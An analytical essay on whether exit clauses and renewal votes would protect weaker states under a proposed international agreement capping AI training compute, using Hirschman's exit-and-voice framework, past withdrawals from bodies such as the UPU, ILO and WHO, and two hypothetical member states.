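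China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. India, the United States and China did not join the twenty-country call for oversight. A column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, advises India to accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models.

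Kratsios's objection doesn't apply very well to the MIRI paper. The United States could veto any CTB decision, so the agency could not impose a new limit on it for more than the 30 days the emergency rule allows. The objection applies much more strongly to countries without a veto.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard way of thinking about this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An organisation's unhappy customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

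Leaving an organisation and complaining from within it can work against each other. Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most demanding critics, while public money covered the lost revenue. But if members cannot leave, the organisation can ignore their complaints without risk of losing them.

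A member's threat to leave strengthens its complaint if the organisation believes the threat and would suffer from the departure. The organisation must also believe that the member will stay if things improve, because otherwise it has no reason to make concessions.

*Insuring the weak*, a working paper by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, turns this into a simple model of an international organisation. Membership is worth θ to a weak state, compared with having no organisation. A core group with enough votes can adopt a policy that transfers an amount *x* from the weak state to itself, leaving the weak state with θ − *x*. If the weak state can leave freely, it will do so once *x* is larger than θ. The core wants it to stay, so it keeps *x* below θ. This happens without anyone making a threat, so a withdrawal clause may protect states even if they never use it.

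The model assumes that the weak state loses nothing by leaving. If it loses an amount *c*, it will stay until *x* exceeds θ + *c*. When θ = 10 and *c* = 0, the core can take at most 10. If the state would have to give up hardware worth 40 to leave, the core can take up to 50, which would leave the state far worse off than if it had never joined.

Daßler and colleagues also found that, among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously. This fits the idea that states ask for a way out when others can outvote them. In the European Union, for example, the eastern European countries secured a right to leave as they joined, after the existing members had given up many of their vetoes. These findings help explain why states want exit clauses, but they don't show whether weak states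 with such a clause were later treated better.

### When the United States threatened to leave

The best example of a successful threat to withdraw is the United States' threat to leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that sets the rates national postal services pay each other to deliver foreign mail. The United States complained that it received too little for delivering small packets, especially from China. The UPU received the US notice of withdrawal on 17 October 2018, which would have taken effect a year later, according to the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019).

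The UPU's governing council agreed that same month to speed up talks on the rates, and by April 2019 it had three proposals ready for the members, according to a UPU timeline. On 25 September a special congress in Geneva approved a compromise by acclamation. USPS's *Postmaster General Statement on the Universal Postal Union Agreement* (2019) welcomed the result, under which the United States could set its own rates from July 2020 and other countries would follow gradually. The United States cancelled its notice in October, before it took effect.

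This threat met all of Hirschman's conditions. The demand was narrow, and a change in the rates could satisfy it. Other members shared the complaint, and the UPU's head said afterwards that the deal had also averted the possible exit of "many other disappointed countries". Leaving would have hurt the United States too, so it had a reason to settle. Supply Chain Dive reported that, about three weeks before the congress, the US Postal Service warned business customers that it might not be able to honour their contract rates if the country left.

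The International Labour Organization (ILO) took longer to satisfy the United States. In November 1975, a few months after the ILO had admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, the American government gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The United States complained that communist governments controlled delegates who were supposed to speak for workers and employers, and that the ILO criticised human rights abuses selectively, condemned countries without proper investigation, and spent too much time on unrelated politics. It left in November 1977, and the ILO lost a quarter of its budget. Over the next two years the ILO introduced secret ballots and criticised Czechoslovakia's treatment of dissidents. President Carter judged that enough had changed, and the United States rejoined in February 1980.

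The ILO case shows that leaving an agency can bring reform when a threat to leave has failed. But the reform depended on the departing member having paid a quarter of the budget, and on other members wanting similar changes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made no such deal with the United States. The United States first gave notice in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it when he took office. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, which took effect on 22 January 2026. His order blamed the WHO for mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform, yielding to political pressure from its members and charging the United States far more than China. These complaints were much broader than the postal one, and because the United States had already tried to leave once, other members had little reason to think that concessions would keep it in.

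The other members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) suggests that this might not have been possible if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. As in Hirschman's railway example, a critic that leaves can no longer block what it objects to. An AI agency might likewise extend its powers more easily once its main critic had left.

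On 7 January 2026 President Trump also announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those were on the list, among them the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the other bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states. The United States mostly chose to leave bodies where it had little influence. It stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

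### How often does leaving bring reform?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About 90 percent of threats to leave ended without a withdrawal, but this does not measure how often threats worked, since a government may drop a threat because it got what it wanted or because it was bluffing. About half of the states that leave eventually return to the same organisation. Some organisations reform before states return, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that exit alone rarely leads to deep change, though they do not give a success rate.

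Two findings about why states leave international organisations count against relying on exit to restrain an AI agency. Organisations with more authority do not lose members more often, which suggests that governments do not usually leave to resist an intrusive agency. States whose power is declining are more likely to leave, because they expect to have less influence later. An exit may therefore have more to do with the state's own position than with the agency's conduct.

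Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that most withdrawals do not destroy an organisation. The departure of a founding member can hasten its end, but the departure of an economically powerful member seems to help it survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns. The United States and China would be both founders and economic powers in most AI agreements, so these findings imply opposite effects if either withdrew. An agreement that caps compute also could not wait years, as the ILO did, for either country to return.

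Even when a threat to withdraw brings change, it may not be the change the state wanted. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that change after threats and exits often makes the organisation stronger, which would not help a government that already thought the agency was too strong.

A threat to withdraw can also weaken the limits an organisation exists to enforce. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over its catch quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left anyway and came back in 1962 after further changes. Whale numbers in the Antarctic kept falling through the 1960s. An AI agency that enforces a compute cap could face the same choice between holding to its limit and losing members.

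### Two states under the MIRI draft

Arden and Belmar are hypothetical members of the MIRI agreement. Arden is a major AI power that has joined the United States and China on the Executive Council. Belmar is a middle power with one monitored cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices.

The CTB now proposes to cut the training limit to 10²³ operations. At half its peak speed, Belmar's cluster would reach the new limit in a little over two days, compared with 23 days for the old one. Belmar suspects the real aim is to protect the leading countries' companies. The table compares what Belmar and Arden could do about this and other disputes.

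| Dispute | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| A lower training limit | Can veto it | Has no vote |
| A surprise inspection of its own sites | Can block it, because the Executive Council must agree unanimously | Must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but can reject individual inspectors |
| An amendment that makes leaving harder | Can block it | Has no vote |
| The agency's budget | Helps to set it and pays a share | Has no vote, and pays nothing that it could withhold |
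| A threat to leave | The others would lose a major AI power | The others would lose a member with one cluster, which it must give up |

Belmar could file a formal complaint, but the Executive Council decides complaints by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The complaints procedure is also meant for disputes between parties, and the CTB is not a party.

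Leaving would not help Belmar much either. It would lose its cluster and still be exposed to military force. The other members would lose little, since Belmar without chips would be no more dangerous to them than Belmar with monitored chips. In Daßler and colleagues' model, the core holds back because a weak state loses little by leaving and the core wants it to stay, but neither condition holds here.

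If Belmar threatened to leave over an unfair inspection, it might no longer be able to buy chipmaking equipment from other members. The Executive Council must approve every transfer of this equipment between members, and it has to consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

Belmar would have more influence if it made something the others needed, as the Netherlands does with its chipmaking machines. It could also act with other middle powers. If twenty of them gave notice together, the CTB could lose its inspection rights in those countries and the intelligence their governments supplied. But each would have to trust the others not to accept a private deal, and each would have to give up its chips within the year.

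Arden can use the exit clause to get more than fair treatment. Suppose it wants an exception so that its largest company can train a model above the limit. It gives notice, and the others have 12 months to decide whether to grant the exception or risk losing the agreement. The Executive Council's veto already protects Arden from abuse, so the exit clause mainly gives it a way to demand favours. The duty to surrender hardware makes the threat less believable because leaving would hurt Arden more, but only if the others think they could enforce that duty against a major power.

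### A conference of all parties

Belmar would have much more say under the version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website. Its vote at the yearly conference would help control the agency's budget and elect ten of the 15 council members under *Article III*. Appointing or removing the agency's head takes two-thirds of the council, so the ten elected members could together remove an abusive head even if all five permanent members of the Security Council objected.

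The website's version also addresses some of the worry about spying. Under its *Article IX*, the agency interviews researchers and places auditors in sensitive organisations, whereas in the paper the United States and China provide the interviewers and auditors. A majority of the council can order a surprise inspection in any country, including the most powerful. Under *Article XIV*, Belmar can also propose amendments and can block them by refusing them.

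Belmar has less protection against changes to the training limits, because it could vote on them only during a two-year term on the council. It would also lose as much by leaving under the website's *Article XV* as under the paper's version. The website's version therefore protects Belmar by giving it a say in decisions.

The United States would probably like this version much less. It would have one vote in 15 on the council and no veto, an arrangement close to the global regulator that Kratsios rejected. The paper gives the United States and China control on the grounds that an agreement probably could not work without both. The features that protect Belmar from those two countries might also keep them from joining.

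### Leaving alone or voting together

A renewal vote differs from exit because members use it together. If the agreement continues only when a majority of parties votes for it, and every party has one vote, Belmar's vote counts as much as Arden's. In an agreement with 60 parties, 30 dissatisfied middle powers could block renewal, which would need 31 votes. They could state their demands before the vote, and none of them would have to give up its chips to make the threat.

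These clauses help if the agency mistreats many countries in the same way, for example by setting limits that suit only those with large AI industries. They do little for a country that the agency singles out. If inspectors copied the training methods of Belmar's only AI company, the other members might sympathise, but few would put the whole agreement at risk over it. Belmar would need a remedy of its own, such as an appeal to a panel of three arbitrators, one chosen by Belmar, one by the agency and the third by the first two.

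The voting rule also determines whether renewal becomes another means of extortion. If every party must agree, any one of them can hold out for favours, and Arden can hold out longest because it would cope best if the agreement ended. A majority vote prevents this, but if Arden lost the vote, it could threaten to leave. Renewal votes therefore protect weak states best when strong states would lose a lot by leaving.

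Ending the whole agreement is also too drastic a response to a badly run agency. The parties could instead vote every few years on whether the agency keeps its optional powers, such as emergency changes to the limits, while the cap and basic inspections continue whatever the result. The agency would need to keep most members satisfied, and a lost vote would not restart the race. Arden might still threaten to leave over the cap, but it could not use the vote on the agency's powers as leverage.

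### Can anyone leave a real halt?

Scher and colleagues would object that much of this misses the point. Their notes on Article XV say that no country, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to build superintelligence or to weaken the world's ability to prevent it. A state that withdraws would therefore still be barred from resuming work towards superintelligence.

If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, this argument is very strong, because an exit clause that let Belmar escape an unfair inspector would also let Arden build what the agreement exists to prevent. They also argue that the alternative is worse for people who fear concentrated power. Without a halt, they expect perhaps one to ten individuals to control superintelligence with little public oversight, which would also leave Belmar without a say.

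But this argument for keeping every state under the limits does not require every state to remain under one particular agency. Scher and colleagues describe an arrangement that separates the two. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan under an AI agreement.

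Belmar could have the same option. If it no longer trusted the CTB, it could leave the agency but remain bound by the cap, keep its cluster and accept inspectors from countries that both it and the Executive Council approved. Those inspectors would report whether Belmar was complying but would not share its code. The United States and China would get less information than under the paper's version, and lenient inspectors might miss a violation. Still, the arrangement would give Belmar a threat it could realistically carry out, and it would not let Arden train above the limit.
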